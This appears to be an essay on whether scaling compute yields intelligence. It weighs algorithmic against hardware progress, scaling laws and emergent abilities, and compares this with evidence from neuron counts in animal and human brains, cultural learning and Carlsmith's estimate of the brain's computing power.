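352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

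The factor of 352 comes from the change from the LSTM to an early transformer, and the 3.7 from Chinchilla, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. The 2.6 covers everything else they counted. The first two, whose value depends on scale, make up 88 per cent of the total when measured logarithmically. Multiplied together, all three factors still fall short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which could come from data or from inventions they didn't test.

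Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, attribute gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to the accumulation of many small improvements rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also attributed only about 20 per cent of the gains to the transformer. But it noted that this estimate could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute effectively, as the later experiments suggest it did.

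The weak point is the extrapolation. Training a transformer with 29 million parameters on the usual 20 words or so per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and the 2023 figure is for a budget some 100,000 times as large. Over that range, a small error in the LSTM's exponent would greatly change the estimate of 352. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, which might do better with the same attention. The main finding is more robust than the 352 estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gains.

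If they are right, much of the 45 per cent in the table should be credited to algorithms and compute jointly. A developer who had stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOPs might have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better algorithms, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have brought. The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is the baseline. Suppose developers keep increasing compute while training transformers with mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each word. Compared with LSTMs, the efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63 per cent a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are always twice as efficient, so the measured growth is zero.

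### Ideas that suit the available machines

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. This put neural networks at a disadvantage for decades. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) notes that a lack of computing power held back even the first ones, which Frank Rosenblatt built in the 1950s. Ordinary processors follow instructions mostly one after another, which suits programs made of written rules. GPUs suit neural networks much better, but companies developed them for video games.

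The type of chip can greatly change how many machines a network needs. In 2012, Google used 1,000 ordinary machines to train a network that learned to pick out cats. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of similar size in a couple of days on three machines with GPUs. Transistors had hardly shrunk in a year, so most of the reduction in machines came from how the transistors were arranged and from software that used them well.

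The transformer also benefited from being well matched to GPUs. An LSTM must process one word before starting the next, which leaves much of a GPU idle, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once. Gundlach and colleagues compared designs by the number of FLOPs they needed, so this advantage doesn't appear in their figures. Chip designers have since built circuits for the calculations that transformers do most. This makes it harder to test other ideas fairly, because they have to run on machines built for transformers.

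Hooker's argument makes it risky to conclude from an idea's failure that the idea was at fault. It doesn't show that a better idea exists and lacks only the right chip. Many ideas fail because they are bad, and a researcher whose idea has failed would often prefer to blame the machine.

### Whether chips are running out of improvements

If ideas need more compute to show their value, a limit on chips would slow progress from ideas as well as from hardware. Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that this limit is close. He is an expert on running models with numbers stored in fewer bits, and says NVIDIA built some of his findings into its chips.

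Dettmers starts with the resources needed to move data. To do a calculation, a chip must move numbers from memory to the circuits that use them. Smaller transistors greatly reduce the resources needed for the calculation, but they help less with the movement, because the resources needed for that grow with the square of the distance. A chip's small, close memory and its larger, more distant memory use the same technology, and the larger one is slower only because it is further away. Memory now takes up nearly all of a chip's area. Dettmers thinks engineers could easily build a chip that did 10 billion billion operations a second, but its memory could not supply numbers fast enough for it to run at that speed. He is arguing that making everything smaller, which was Feynman's remedy for distance, can bring little further improvement.

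He dates the peak of GPU performance per dollar to about 2018. He says later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as circuits for multiplying whole blocks of numbers, faster memory, and number formats that shrank to 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expects improvements in how chips work together in racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also argues that steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to supply most of that growth at little extra cost, but now companies have to pay for it. In December 2025 he predicted that scaling could continue for one or perhaps two more years.

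The point about number formats is hard to rebut, because a format can go from 4 bits to 2 and from 2 to 1, but no shorter. Dettmers's own research suggests that going below 4 bits already loses more than it gains. His claim that GPUs have stopped improving is less convincing, because he reaches it by setting aside most of the ways they improved. A series of one-off features can keep a trend going for a long time if engineers keep finding new ones. He has good reasons to think they won't, but he hasn't proved it.

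His deadline has not fully passed, and AI has not obviously stalled. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in one batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. These results don't refute him, since better training methods could have produced them without better chips.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied that developers waste most of the compute they already have. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he estimates that leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' theoretical speed, and that running finished models often uses less than 10 per cent. He adds that today's models are a "lagging indicator", because developers trained them on older chips and the newest clusters, with over 100,000 GPUs, had yet to show their effect.

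Fu is right that developers could use their chips better, but the possible gain is limited. Raising utilisation from 20 per cent to a perfect 100 would gain them a factor of five. Training compute has been growing about four times a year, so that would replace about 14 months of growth. Larger clusters come mostly from more spending, which Dettmers says can't continue. Low utilisation also partly supports Dettmers, because a common cause is circuits waiting for data. The summary of the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), which featured both men, describes the same disagreement, with Dettmers stressing the burden of moving data and Fu the performance that developers leave unused. Together AI sells access to GPUs, so it has an interest in the answer.

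If Dettmers is right about chips but the other two factors in the table continue, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold, and a decade's growth would take twelve years. The delay would be much longer if growth in spending also slowed, as it must at some point, because ten more years at 2.5-fold a year would make spending about 9,500 times as large. Only the threefold yearly gain from algorithms would then be left. According to Gundlach and colleagues, most of that gain depended on growing compute, so it would shrink too.

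### An experiment that could separate them

The cleanest test would compare old and new methods on both old and new machines. For example, researchers could train a 2012 image-recognition method and a current one to the same accuracy, on a 2012 computer and on a current one. The contributions of hardware and ideas would be separable if the new method cut training time by the same proportion on both machines, but not if it helped a little on the old machine and enormously on the new one. The comparison should measure time and money, because counting FLOPs doesn't show how well a method suits a machine.

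Researchers have done parts of this experiment. The Swiss team's work on handwritten digits in 2010 tested an old method on a new machine. Gwern's *‘AI hardware’ directory* lists a 2026 project that does the reverse, running a transformer with 25,000 parameters on a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982. But any computer can run a small enough transformer, so the informative test would be whether a Commodore 64 could train one that beat the methods of its time. Researchers could organise a full version like Patel and Han's grid, which crossed recipes with data. They would have to tune each method again for each machine, or the old methods would lose partly because they were poorly tuned.

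Such an experiment would show how well an idea works on a given machine, but not whether anyone would have discovered it using that machine. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods may do worse than their rivals at small scale and better at large scale. A researcher with a small computer would test such a method, see it do worse, and reasonably reject it.

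## Whether scaling produces new abilities

Feynman expected computers with millions of times as many elements to be faster and to have new qualitative features. A difference in amount sometimes becomes a difference in kind. A single water molecule is neither liquid nor solid, but a large number of them form ice when cold enough, although no molecule has changed. However, freezing is an awkward model for scaling because it depends on temperature, and adding water to a pond at 20 °C only makes the pond bigger.

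In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson chose examples in which size matters more directly. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen passes through the base and inverts the pyramid about 30 billion times a second, so over any ordinary length of time the molecule points neither way. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and inverts at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has seen it invert at a measurable rate, though in theory it eventually would. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms and stays left-handed or right-handed for good, even though the laws that govern all these molecules favour neither hand.

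Anderson concluded that people can know every law that governs the parts of a system and still be unable to work out what the whole will do. Physicists had all the basic laws needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, 30 years before anyone explained it.

These cases answer one argument against thinking machines, that because a transistor only switches on and off, a trillion transistors can only switch. They don't show that a particular collection will acquire a particular property, and a big heap of sand usually has no new property besides its size. Anderson warned that there might be "no useful parallel" between the simplest cases in physics and the complex ones in biology and culture. If nobody can foresee the whole from the parts, nobody can tell whether enough transistors would be intelligent without building the larger systems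 and measuring them.

### What scaling laws measure

AI researchers have measured very carefully how well language models predict text. A model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

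Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and found that this formula fitted the results:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The term *A*/*N*^*α* is the extra error from a limited number of parameters, and *B*/*D*^*β* is the extra error from limited training on limited text. *A* and *B* set the size of these errors, and *α* and *β* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Researchers find *E*, *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* by fitting the formula to measured losses.

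With *α* near 0.34, increasing the number of parameters tenfold divides the parameter term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and does not change *E*. To divide the parameter term by ten, a developer would need nearly 900 times as many parameters.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to results from a collection of web text called C4, and got 0.353 for both *α* and *β*. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training, its values give

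1.869 + 0.078 + 0.077 ≈ 2.02

Ten times as many parameters would bring this down to 1.98, a fall of about 2 per cent. Even an unlimited number of parameters would only bring it down to 1.95 without more training text.

Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to test their findings. Gopher had four times as many parameters, 280 billion, but was trained on fewer tokens, 300 billion, and used about the same amount of compute. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, over 7 points more than Gopher.

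Developers had made models like Gopher so large partly because of an earlier scaling law. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model and text should grow equally, each to about 3.2 times its previous size. They attributed part of the difference to the training schedule in the earlier experiments, which suited long runs and made short ones look worse than they needed to. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of text to parameters hardly changes with scale because it depends on the difference between *α* and *β*, which is close to zero.

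A scaling law can describe many experiments well and still lead researchers to make bad decisions. It also becomes less reliable far from the data used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula describes their own models well, but that when researchers fit it to smaller models, its predictions for larger ones get worse as the gap in compute grows.

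### Why lower loss is not a measure of intelligence

A model can reduce its loss by learning spelling, common phrases or the names of footballers. Learning to reason can also reduce the loss, but perhaps only slightly. Suppose that in a detective story of 100,000 tokens, the detective names the murderer. A model that has followed the clues gives the right name a probability of 0.9, while a model that hasn't followed them gives it 0.1. If the two models do equally well on every other token, their average losses differ by about 0.00002.

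However, after a model has learned the easy things, its remaining errors include failing to predict the murderer's name in a detective story or the answer to a sum. People who expect a lot from scaling argue that a model has to acquire abilities like reasoning to keep reducing its loss. Chinchilla's exam results fit this argument, since the model with the lower loss also scored higher. But nobody can use the formula to predict which abilities a given reduction in loss will bring, because it contains no term for abilities.

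*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) explains why researchers read the same curves differently. Those who think of intelligence as a single capacity take steady improvement across many tasks as a sign that models are approaching it, while those who think there are many kinds of intelligence, each suited to its own surroundings, see a program getting better at particular tests. The second group favours examples such as the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking distance and direction, a method that would fail badly in a forest.

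The ant shows that a creature can excel at one task without being generally intelligent. But people with maps navigate well in both deserts and forests, so the ant doesn't show that such breadth is impossible. Evidence of how far training on one kind of task improves performance on very different ones would help settle the matter.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities appeared suddenly as language models grew. As *Emergence* (2025) recounts, they cited Anderson's article and defined emergence as a qualitative change in behaviour that results from quantitative changes in a system. They called an ability emergent if small models lacked it and large models had it. Typically, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it.

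Adding three-digit numbers is one of the clearest cases. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Extending a line through the first two figures would not have predicted the third.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that accuracy can leap while the probabilities the model gives the right tokens improve smoothly. This happens because many tests give no credit for a nearly right answer. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and mistakes on different steps are independent, its chance of success is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

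| Accuracy per step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A researcher who measured only success on the whole task would see very little change as accuracy per step rose from 0.50 to 0.70, but would see the success rate jump from 35 to 90 per cent as accuracy per step rose from 0.90 to 0.99.

The same reasoning removes the jump in addition scores. Suppose each answer has three digits and the model is equally likely to get each one right. Scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent then correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of digits right. For each doubling of the model's size, the score on whole sums rose by about 6 points between the first two models and 19 points between the last two. The share of correct digits rose by about 19 points and then 13, so it did not accelerate. This calculation is rough, because carrying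 makes the digits depend on one another, but it shows how much the marking method can contribute to an apparent jump.

Schaeffer's objection is a good one about prediction, because if an underlying measure improves smoothly, researchers who track it have a chance of seeing a new ability coming. It is weaker against the claim that large models can do new things. An accountant needs the whole sum to be right, and a model that gets 80 per cent of sums right is useful in ways that one that gets 1 per cent right isn't. Gradual improvement can also produce a large gain on longer tasks. If accuracy per step rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, success on a task of 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

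Later work has not fully settled the dispute. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a reply by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only when a model's loss falls below a certain threshold, whether or not the metric is smooth. They proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size. That definition accounts for Chinchilla, which was smaller than Gopher but better trained. Other researchers argue that many supposedly new abilities are uses of one ability, in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Larger models do this better, and they also follow instructions better after further training.

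Krakauer and colleagues think both sides use the word "emergence" too loosely. In physics, it means a simpler description becomes possible. For example, an engineer can use water's pressure and density to predict how it flows, without following each molecule. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to look inside it and find that it had reorganised around some simpler structure. They mention one promising case, in which loss fell more sharply at the same time as a new internal structure for grammar appeared.

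They also doubt the comparison with freezing. Temperature is a single number, while the "scale" of a language model covers billions of parameters and huge amounts of text that people wrote. Water freezes without any examples to copy, but a language model may gain an ability because its training text contained many examples of it, in which case the ability came from the text and not from size. A sudden jump in ability might also have a more ordinary explanation than a phase transition. A program that lacks its last few lines does nothing useful until someone adds them.

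These warnings about the physics are fair, but they matter less to whether scaling works. If a model learned addition from its training text and could do so only because it was large, then scale was necessary for the ability, whatever people call it. Krakauer and colleagues raise the more serious doubt that accumulating abilities may never produce intelligence. A calculator contains many clever methods, but it can't see an analogy between two of them or adapt one to a new purpose. On their view, intelligence means doing more with less, as when Newton's inverse-square law for gravity also helped physicists describe electricity and sound. An enormous model is a poor candidate by that standard. But if general intelligence means broad competence, a machine that could do almost any intellectual task would have it, even if it worked very wastefully.

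Nobody has a theory of which tasks language models will master by getting larger and which would require a change in the models' internal structure.

### Three kinds of scaling

Until about 2024, "scaling" usually meant training larger models on more text. Developers now also use the word for doing more reinforcement learning and for using more computation to produce each answer.

The returns to larger models are the best measured. With the fitted values above, a developer who uses ten times the compute and splits the increase equally between model size and training text removes about a third of the avoidable error. The next tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left. But Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality text later this decade, though models may be able to generate some of their own training data.

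Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should build systems of specialised agents instead of relying on one ever-larger model. They prove that if different tasks need different parameters, a single model trained on all of them ends up with a compromise that performs worse than a set of specialists. They also calculate that the specialists' error can fall exponentially faster. However, that calculation gives the specialists a big advantage by assuming that something reliably sends each task to the right specialist, which can then use the task's simple structure, while the single model has to learn without such help. A large network can learn to sort tasks internally, and mixture-of-experts models do this by design.

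Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often include reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have recently begun to use as much compute as the initial training on text, or more. Reinforcement learning can bring very large gains where a program can easily score the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any person at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no change to its design along the way. But most work lacks the definite result that a game has. Genewein and colleagues think that self-improvement might stall if developers can't produce good feedback as fast as they produce compute.

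A model can use more compute at the time of answering by writing out a long chain of reasoning, or by producing many answers and choosing one. The benefit of many attempts depends on how often the model is right and whether anything can recognise a right answer. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5 per cent of its attempts, and a checker can tell when it has succeeded. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is

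1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, 100 attempts give it a 0.01 per cent chance of solving the problem, and more attempts do not help with a problem it cannot solve at all.

When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it said performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more computation spent on each answer. On a mathematics competition for school pupils, o1 scored 74 per cent with one attempt at each problem, 83 per cent when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93 per cent when a scoring program ranked 1,000 answers. Using 64 times the compute added 9 points, and using about 16 times more again, with a better way of choosing answers, added another 10. The gains were real but required much more compute, and they came in a subject where answers are easy to mark.

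The kinds of scaling also conflict. A larger model needs more compute for every token it writes, so the same amount of compute allows fewer or shorter attempts. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect model sizes to grow more slowly than before.

Reinforcement learning and longer answers involve both new ideas and more hardware, at different steps. Asking an old model the same question 1,000 times takes no new idea except a way to pick the best answer. Training a model to reason at length, notice its mistakes and start again was a change of method. Developers could then get further gains by adding compute, which is scaling in the ordinary sense. Giving a 2020 model a thousand times as much compute for each answer would probably have wasted most of it, and the new method would have achieved little on the computers of 1976.

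This makes some predictions about scaling hard to judge. In 2024, one person could have predicted that larger models would soon bring smaller gains, and another that more compute would keep bringing progress, and both could have been right. If "scaling" covers every method that uses a lot of compute, hardly any result could count against the claim that scaling works. Genewein and colleagues class longer reasoning as an evolution of the current approach. They also report a fairly broad consensus that the approach as it stands won't reach human-level general intelligence. Besides the weaknesses in memory and continuous learning that the AAAI report described, they mention unreliable decision-making. Researchers will need ideas to fix these, though perhaps not revolutionary ones.

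### Whether quantity leads to qualitative leaps

Genewein and colleagues leave open whether enough scaling leads to qualitative leaps. They accept that at least some apparent jumps come from the metric. They give reasons to think the answer depends on the type of problem.

More compute makes a chess program stronger, which suggests that more search means more intelligence, though brute force alone does badly even in chess. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every line would have to run over 1,000 times faster (35 × 35) to see one move further ahead for each player. Chess programs improved so much because their designers also found ways to ignore most lines. Genewein and colleagues say that breakthroughs generally come from more efficient search of this kind.

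Their strongest caution concerns problems that computer scientists call NP-hard. Every known method that solves all cases of such a problem needs explosively more work as the problem gets bigger. One example is finding the shortest route that visits a number of cities and returns home. Going from 20 cities to 21 multiplies the number of possible routes by 20. If a computer that tries every route became 1,000 times faster, it could handle 22 cities in the time it used to need for 20.

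In practice, delivery companies plan routes with far more stops than that, using shortcuts that find a good route without proving it is the best. Genewein and colleagues note that the theoretical limits often describe the worst case and that approximate answers may take much less work. The limits also apply to people, who have no better way to find the shortest route. So NP-hard problems don't show that scaling will stop short of human intelligence, though they do show that in some fields a better method helps more than almost any amount of hardware.

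Genewein and colleagues then argue the other side. Suppose someone has built a system about as intelligent as a person, and more compute lets them run millions or billions of copies, each much faster than a human. They find it hard to deny that the copies together would be superintelligent, even though no single copy would be. They suggest that the main question may then be whether developers can keep scaling for long enough, since scaling takes ever more money, energy and materials.

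The argument is plausible if the copies can cooperate, but it starts from a system that already matches a person, so it can't show that scaling would produce the first such system. People can divide up a problem and write down what they learn, so the staff of a university together know more than any one professor. A billion of Vinge's fast dogs would do far more thinking than the staff of a university, but they couldn't write any of it down.

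## What brains show about size and intelligence

Brains range from a few hundred neurons to hundreds of billions, and neurons work in broadly similar ways in all of them. Brains are therefore the best natural evidence on whether adding more of the same parts can produce a new kind of mind. If intelligence depended only on the number of neurons, the animals with the most neurons would be the most intelligent.

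### Counting neurons

For years scientists said that the human brain had 100 billion neurons, though nobody could point to a study that had counted them. In the 2000s the Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to count them. Researchers grind brain tissue in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They stir the mixture, count the nuclei in a tiny sample, and multiply to estimate the total. A stain shows which nuclei came from neurons.

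The human total came to about 86 billion. Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*, argues that this is what one would expect of a primate with a brain as big as ours. Chimpanzees have an estimated 28 billion neurons and gorillas 33 billion, according to *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*

The figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain because it is an average from only four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that a sample this small is compatible with a true average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The only other such study he found, of five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion. But even 61 billion is nearly twice the number in a gorilla's brain.

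The elephant is a much more serious problem for anyone who thinks that total brain size determines intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human figure. Of these, 97.5 per cent were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, among other things. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer heavily involved in perceiving and planning, weighed twice as much as a person's but had a third as many neurons.

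| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 0.5 kg | 33 billion | about 8 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |

The difference is partly one of miniaturisation. In most groups of mammals, neurons get larger as the cortex gains more of them, so a big cortex has fewer than its weight suggests. Primate neurons have stayed small. A milligram of human grey matter holds about 21,000 neurons and a milligram of the elephant's about 3,700. At human density the elephant's cortex would hold

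21,450 neurons per mg × 1,431,500 mg ≈ 31 billion

or nearly twice as many as ours. Crows and their relatives also have densely packed neurons, and they match monkeys on many tests with far smaller brains.

The number of neurons in the cortex predicts intelligence better than brain weight or the total number of neurons does. However, Herculano-Houzel settled on the cortex partly because of the elephant. She had earlier proposed that cognitive ability follows the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, but elephants have far more of these than humans do. Because she adjusted the hypothesis to fit the elephant, it needs to be tested on new cases.

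In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) found 3.2 billion neurons in the whale's cortex, close to what they had predicted from related land mammals. Other researchers, who counted cells in thin slices under a microscope, had estimated nearly 13 billion for the minke whale and over 37 billion for the pilot whale, more than twice the human number. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suspect that the older studies sampled too little tissue. They may well be right, but they counted half the brain of one animal, and Herculano-Houzel is one of them. A recount of the pilot whale would be a harder test.

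The intelligence of large animals is also hard to measure. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, Herculano-Houzel suggests that an elephant may have failed a test of self-control because it had too few neurons in the front of its cortex, but she concedes that it may not have cared about the food. Critics have objected more strongly to her extension of the method to dinosaurs. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* rejects her proposal that *Tyrannosaurus* shared important mental abilities with monkeys and apes, because nobody can count an extinct animal's neurons or observe it solving problems.

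### More of the same, or something new

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that there is "no fundamental difference" between the minds of people and those of the higher animals. The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disagreed in a 2008 paper, "Darwin's mistake". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they argued that people have a unique grasp of relations between relations. Many animals can learn to pick out two shapes that are the same. But recognising that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse requires comparing two relations, which cannot be seen the way shapes can. Penn and his colleagues thought this ability lay behind abstract thought, causal reasoning and the understanding of other minds. If so, a bigger brain might only improve the abilities that apes already have.

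In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) defend Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ in degree. They define information capacity as how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time, and they argue that people have much more of it than other animals. Their best example is the pattern ABAB. The repetition of AB only appears with the fourth item, so an animal that can hold only three items in mind will never discover it. An animal that can hold four may discover it and apply it to CDCD. One more item of memory makes a new kind of rule available. Vinge's fast dog would be no better at this, because thinking faster would not let it hold more items in mind.

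Cantlon and Piantadosi support the example with a computer model that looks for short programs to describe sequences. For sequences of up to about four items, there was generally no program shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner would just memorise the sequence. Patterns started to appear in longer sequences.

Animal studies show large differences between species on very simple tasks. In one, the animal has to pick the odd one out of three wooden objects to get food. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy, and monkeys took 3,508. Children aged three to five needed 203, and six-year-olds 96. Humans are unlikely to have evolved a special ability for this particular task, so the difference looks like a general advantage in learning.

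The same paper answers Penn and his colleagues. Chimpanzees that have learned plastic tokens for "same" and "different" can match one relation to another, and crows can manage simple versions of the task. Young children often fail such tasks and improve gradually as their general capacity grows. Although the chimpanzees needed tokens that people had invented, the tokens shouldn't have helped if ape brains wholly lacked the ability.

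A more awkward finding for the capacity theory is that chimpanzees, after a year's practice at remembering where numerals had flashed on a screen, did about as well as people with five items. If analogies require holding four items in mind, those chimpanzees seem to have had enough capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that people do better at most other memory games. In one where players turn over cards to find pairs, chimpanzees and macaques struggled to keep track of four cards, while people could track twelve. This may be right, but it means that researchers can't measure capacity with a single test. Cantlon and Piantadosi admit that capacity is hard to measure directly. Until someone can do so, researchers risk inferring an animal's low capacity from its failure at a task and then using that low capacity to explain the failure.

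They also appeal to a theorem about computers. If a machine's working memory grows more slowly than a certain very low rate as its input gets longer, the machine can recognise only patterns that need a fixed number of memory states. It can check that a string goes ABABAB, but it can't check, for strings of every length, that a run of As is followed by an equal run of Bs. With memory that grows faster, it can. The theorem turns a difference in amount into a difference in kind, but only for inputs of unlimited length. Every real brain has a fixed limit, so strictly speaking humans differ from apes only in degree. People lose track of "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which has only two levels of embedding.

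Finally, Cantlon and Piantadosi appeal to the same history of machine learning as Sutton. The parallel is fair, but someone who uses language models to make the capacity theory more plausible can't then use the theory as independent evidence that language models will keep improving.

Overall, the evidence favours Darwin's view that human and animal minds share the same basic ingredients. Nobody has found a type of thinking in people that has no trace in other animals and that clearly explains the other differences. It doesn't follow that size alone made the difference, because evolution changed the brain's design as it added neurons. *Of mice and men*, a 2025 paper, reports that human neurons branch differently from those of mice, in ways that set their networks apart. The effect of an increase in size also depends on the design. A person has roughly three times as many neurons as a gorilla.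 OpenAI's GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but nobody thinks the gap between the two models was 30 times as wide as the gap between a gorilla and a person.

### What culture added

Human brains have been about their present size for well over 100,000 years. People with those brains made stone tools for most of that time and have since built space telescopes, with no change in the number of neurons.

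The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human brilliance comes from communities that share information and pass it on across generations, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023). Exact numbers are an example. Studies of different cultures have shown that people need number words to think reliably about exact quantities such as seven, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports. Psychologists had long assumed that everyone could do this. No other species has such concepts, but some people don't have them either, which suggests that they are learned from a culture rather than innate.

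This gives some support to the view that the program is the missing part, since the same hardware did far more once people had better programs to run on it. But culture needs a learner who can absorb it. In one study, researchers gave a bonobo and a child similar language training, including a keyboard of symbols, from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.9 meaningful units to 3.2. The bonobo's stayed at about 1.15, though it understood much longer sentences than it produced. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that an ape given human lessons still lacks the capacity to use them fully. The two accounts fit together quite well, with a moderate increase in capacity making it possible to accumulate culture, and culture producing most of the visible difference.

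If that is right, the performance of language models is weaker evidence that they can discover things themselves than the same performance would be from a creature that had grown up without books, because the models learn from what people have already written.

### How much computing a brain does

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the most careful attempt to estimate the brain's computing power in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods.

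The one he trusts most adds up the signals that pass between neurons. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron affects another. On average each carries a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. Modelling the effect of one signal might take between 1 and 100 FLOPs. The low and high ends are therefore

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

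Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale, is enough to do the brain's tasks. He gives less weight to methods like Moravec's, which scale up from the retina or the visual cortex, because the retina is unlike the rest of the brain and nobody is sure what the visual cortex computes.

Physics supplies a rough ceiling. Erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* × ln 2 of energy, a limit known as Landauer's principle. A brain runs on about 20 watts at 310 degrees above absolute zero, so it can erase at most

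20 / (1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.69) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second

If the brain's equivalent of a FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more FLOP/s than the number of bits it can erase per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s to match the brain at under 10 per cent.

All these figures apply only if the computer has the right software and enough memory to keep its processors busy. Carlsmith notes that he is not a neuroscientist, and he suspects that the experts willing to talk to him leaned towards low numbers. Even an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way is useful, because computing power has grown by much more than that.

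When Carlsmith wrote, a leading AI chip costing about $10,000 did 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of his central estimate. NVIDIA's Rubin does 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, fifty times that estimate, though only with 4-bit numbers. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that led the world ranking in November 2025, does about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ with 64-bit numbers, well above the top of his main range. A cluster of 100,000 Rubin chips would in theory do 5 × 10²¹ operations a second with 4-bit numbers, more than Carlsmith's pessimistic figure.

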